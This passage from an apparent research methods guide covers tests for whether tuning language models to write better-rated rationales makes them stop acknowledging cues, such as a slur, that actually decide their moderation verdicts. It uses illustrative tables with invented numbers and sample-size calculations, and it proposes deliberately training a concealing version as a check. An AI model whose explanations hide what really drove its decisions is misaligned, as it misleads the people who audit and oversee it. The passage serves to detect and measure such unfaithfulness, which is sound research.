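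One e-SNLI pair has two women at a bar in the premise and three in the hypothesis. When the editor changed the hypothesis to "Three women are together at a bar", the verdict switched from contradiction to entailment. The new rationale, "Two women are three women", fails the test because it does not mention "together", the word that changed the verdict. The word may have only drawn the model's attention to something else in the pair, but the paper argues that a rationale should still mention it.

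The failure rate depends on how hard the researcher looks for failures. For one joint model on e-SNLI, random words exposed failures on 23% of the test items, the editor on 26%, and the two together on 35%. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs the same list of insertions for every version. An editor trained against the starting model could also be better at finding that model's weaknesses than those of the tuned versions. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) instead uses a GPT model to write 20 insertions for each case, with quality checks.

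### Counting changes in probability

The counterfactual test ignores how much an insertion changes a label's probability. An insertion that moves the probability from 49% to 51% counts as important, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% does not. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) sets out to correct this.

Their *correlational counterfactual test* measures an insertion's impact by the total variation distance:

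impact = ½ · Σ |P(label before) − P(label after)|, summed over the labels.

If inserting a word lowers the probability of "remove" from 0.90 to 0.30, the probability of "keep" rises by the same amount, and the impact is 0.60. The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between impact and whether the rationale mentions the inserted word.

The two tests can rank rationales differently. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the original test found fewer failures on a set of commonsense questions (24.1%) than on e-SNLI (29.3%), but the correlation was also much lower on the commonsense questions (0.083 against 0.411). The commonsense rationales were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not the words mattered.

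In their 2025 paper, Siegel and colleagues found that a simpler version, which records only whether the verdict changed, accounts for 92% of the variance in the original correlation. It needs no access to the model's probabilities. They also showed that the correlation can change when the rationales have not. Let T be the share of rationales that mention a word that changed the verdict, F the share that mention a word that did not, and k the number of insertions that changed the verdict divided by the number that did not. Then

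correlation = √k · (T − F) / √[(T·k + F) · ((1 − T)·k + 1 − F)].

With T = 0.6 and F = 0.2, the correlation is 0.41 if half the insertions change the verdict (k = 1). If only about one in 21 insertions changes it (k = 0.05), the correlation drops to 0.21. Tuning that made the verdicts more stable would lower the correlation even if the model explained itself as before, so T and F should always be reported with the correlation.

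Siegel and colleagues allow for differences in length by asking for rationales at five lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive, and plotting T against F for each. The area under the curve ranges from 0.5, where mentions are unrelated to which words mattered, to 1. If tuning only makes rationales shorter by default, this area should change little.

The insertions are single adjectives or adverbs, and many sound odd, so Siegel and colleagues kept only the most natural 5%. The test also misses redundant reasons, such as a slur in a post that already contains a clear threat. For cues like these, the researcher should remove each one separately and then both together.

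### Testing the logic of a rationale

For inference tasks, the researcher can turn the rationale into a new test case. In *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) extract the relation that a rationale states between two things and rewrite the hypothesis to match it.

| Original verdict | Relation in the rationale | Expected verdict after the rewrite |
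|---|---|---|
| Entailment | A is the same as B | Entailment |
| Contradiction | A is not B | Entailment |
| Neutral | A does not imply B | Entailment for one rewrite, neutral for another |

In the race-track example, the model labels "running around his yard" a contradiction and gives the rationale that a race track is not usually in a yard. If that is the real reason, changing the hypothesis to "running around a race track" should change the verdict to entailment. The score is 1 minus the distance between the model's actual prediction and the expected one.

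This method needs no separate simulator, and because the rewrite keeps the hypothesis's original form, the phrasing of the rationale can't reveal the verdict. To test the method, Sia and colleagues produced bad rationales by withholding most of the input from the explainer. All three kinds of bad rationale scored −0.055 or lower on their measure, compared with 0.126 for the normal ones. LAS, the simulator-based score, ranked rationales written from the label alone above the normal ones.

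The rewriting can easily go wrong. Given the hypothesis "the boy is outside" and a rationale about tire swings, a naive substitution produces "the boy is a tire swing". Some human rationales were also too poor to support the expected verdict. Sia and colleagues excluded these rationales from their main comparison with human judgments, and the results were negative when they included them. Even with a perfect rewrite, passing the test shows only that the model's verdict in a new case follows the rationale's logic, and a different feature could still have determined the original verdict.

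### A result that would show decoupling

The next two tables use invented numbers for 1,000 posts that contain a slur. For simplicity, each version of the model gives every post one verdict with the slur and one without it.

| | Starting model | Verdicts only | Rationales only | Both | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale quality (0–10) | 5.8 | 5.8 | 7.6 | 7.5 | 5.7 |
| Verdict accuracy | 84% | 87% | 84% | 87% | 84% |
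| Verdicts that depend on the slur | 30% | 31% | 30% | 31% | 30% |
| Slur acknowledged where the verdict depends on it | 60% | 58% | 20% | 22% | 59% |
| Slur acknowledged where it does not | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Silent reliance, as a share of all posts | 12% | 13% | 24% | 24% | 12% |

The slur decides 300 verdicts both before and after the rationale tuning. The starting model's rationales omit the slur in 120 of those cases, and the rationales from the rationales-only version omit it in 240. Neither the random-order control nor the verdicts-only version shows a similar change, so the grader's preferences probably caused it. The correlation between a verdict depending on the slur and its rationale acknowledging that falls from 0.53 to 0.32.

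False admissions also become rarer, falling from 10% to 2%. When a tuned rationale attributes the verdict to the slur, it is right 81% of the time, up from 72%. A researcher who checked only the rationales that mention the slur would conclude that tuning had improved them.

### A result that only looks like decoupling

| | Starting model | Rationales only |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale quality (0–10) | 5.8 | 7.6 |
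| Verdict accuracy | 84% | 84% |
| Slur acknowledged, all rationales | 25% | 15% |
| Correlation between dependence and acknowledgment | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Verdicts that depend on the slur | 30% | 10% |
| Slur acknowledged where the verdict depends on it | 60% | 60% |
| Slur acknowledged where it does not | 10% | 10% |
| Silent reliance, as a share of all posts | 12% | 4% |

The rows after the first four rule out decoupling for this cue. The first four alone would suggest it, because quality rises, accuracy holds, and both acknowledgment and the correlation fall. But the correlation falls only because the slur now decides fewer verdicts. When the slur does decide a verdict, the tuned model is as likely as before to mention it.

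The 100 verdicts that still depend on the slur may be unusual, perhaps because the slur is so prominent in those posts that any rationale would mention it. The researcher should therefore also compare how often the rationales acknowledge the slur before and after tuning, using only the posts where the slur decided both versions' verdicts.

### How many cases

Ferreira and colleagues' BiasQA result, a rise from about 14% to 21% in unfaithful explanations, is a reasonable size of effect to plan for. If the two versions see different posts, the number needed for each is

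n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The value 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With p₁ = 0.14 and p₂ = 0.21, n is about 460.

Testing both versions on the same posts is more efficient, because some posts are hard for both. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for this case, which subtracts

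2ρ · √[p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)]

from the term in square brackets. Here ρ is the correlation between the two versions' results on the same post. At ρ = 0.5, the researcher needs about 232 posts. On 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing typically cut the number of cases needed by a factor of about 2.15. By the same formula, the 315 BiasQA questions were enough to detect the rise reliably only if the correlation was at least about 0.32.

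Kotawala also warns against the common mistake of adjusting for pairing by taking the figure that several sample-size calculators report for unpaired tests and multiplying it by 1 − ρ. For these rates, that gives about 115 posts, half the correct number.

McNemar's test, the usual test for paired results, uses only the posts where the two versions differ. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of video question-answering systems, explains that the other cases carry no information about which version is better. Suppose that, of the rationales for 232 posts, 26 become unfaithful after tuning and 9 become faithful. The test compares 26 with 9, and a split that uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

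These figures apply to silent reliance as a share of all posts. Measuring acknowledgment takes more posts, because only those where the cue changed the verdict can be used. Detecting a fall in acknowledgment from 60% to 50% takes about 385 such posts per version in an unpaired comparison. If the cue decides 30% of verdicts, each version must be tested on about 1,280 posts. Detecting a fall from 2% to 0.3% would take more than 600 posts per version where the cue changed the verdict, although the formula is rough for rates this low.

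Testing five separate cues with a standard correction for multiple tests raises the 460 to about 680. Using several insertions into the same post raises the number further, because they are not independent. Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping can understate standard errors by up to a factor of three. Adding posts can't make up for too few training runs, since a difference between two runs may come from the random seed.

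### Which tests to combine

| Test | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Removing planted and natural cues | Reliance that the rationales stop acknowledging | Cues that nobody thought to remove |
| Inserting words | Unexpected words that change the verdict without a mention | Redundant reasons, longer phrases and synonyms |
| Logical counterfactuals | Rationales whose logic the model does not follow | Whether that logic decided the original verdict |
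| Predicting verdicts on related posts | Rationales that mislead readers about other verdicts | Good arguments that are not self-reports, unless the test includes borrowed rationales |
| Deletion scores | Extractive rationales that the verdict does not need | Outside facts, and changes in how the model handles damaged text |
| CC-SHAP | Verdicts and rationales that draw on different words | Whether the rationale is true |

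A moderation team should run at least the cue test, the insertion test and the prediction test. The cue test gives the clearest result for a known cause, the insertion test is used to find unknown ones, and the prediction test shows whether the rationales still help readers. Logical counterfactuals are worth adding for an inference task. Deletion scores suit extractive rationales, and CC-SHAP is best used as supporting evidence.

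These tests will sometimes disagree. The cue test may show more silent reliance while the prediction test improves, and both results can be right, as with the two studies of OLMo 3. Comparing acceptable cues with disreputable ones would help explain the difference. If the correlation falls while T and F hold steady, how often the insertions matter has probably changed. If deletion scores change just as much in the random-order control, the model may now handle incomplete text differently. If silent reliance rises mainly because the verdicts depend more on the cue, as with the Gemma reward model in BiasQA, the problem is more in the verdicts than in the rationales.

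### A result that would count against decoupling

A null result is informative only if the experiment could have found the effect. Graders who took no part in the training must find that quality clearly rose, and the starting model must have acknowledged the cues often enough for a fall to be visible. It also helps to train another version to conceal a cue, using pairs in which the preferred rationale never mentions it. If the tests can't detect concealment in that version, their failure to detect it in other versions is only weak evidence that it is absent.

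The researcher should also decide in advance how large a rise in silent reliance would matter. Suppose the rate is 14% both before and after tuning, with a correlation of 0.5 between versions. With 460 shared posts, the 95% confidence interval for the change is about 3.2 percentage points either way, which would rule out a rise of 7 points but not a rise of 2.

The strongest evidence against decoupling would be a rationales-only version that writes clearly better rationales, relies on the cues as much as before, and acknowledges them not meaningfully less often than the random-order control. These results would have to hold across training runs and for disreputable cues as well as acceptable ones. If the model acknowledged a cue more often where it affected the verdict but not where it didn't, that would suggest training for quality had made the rationales more faithful.
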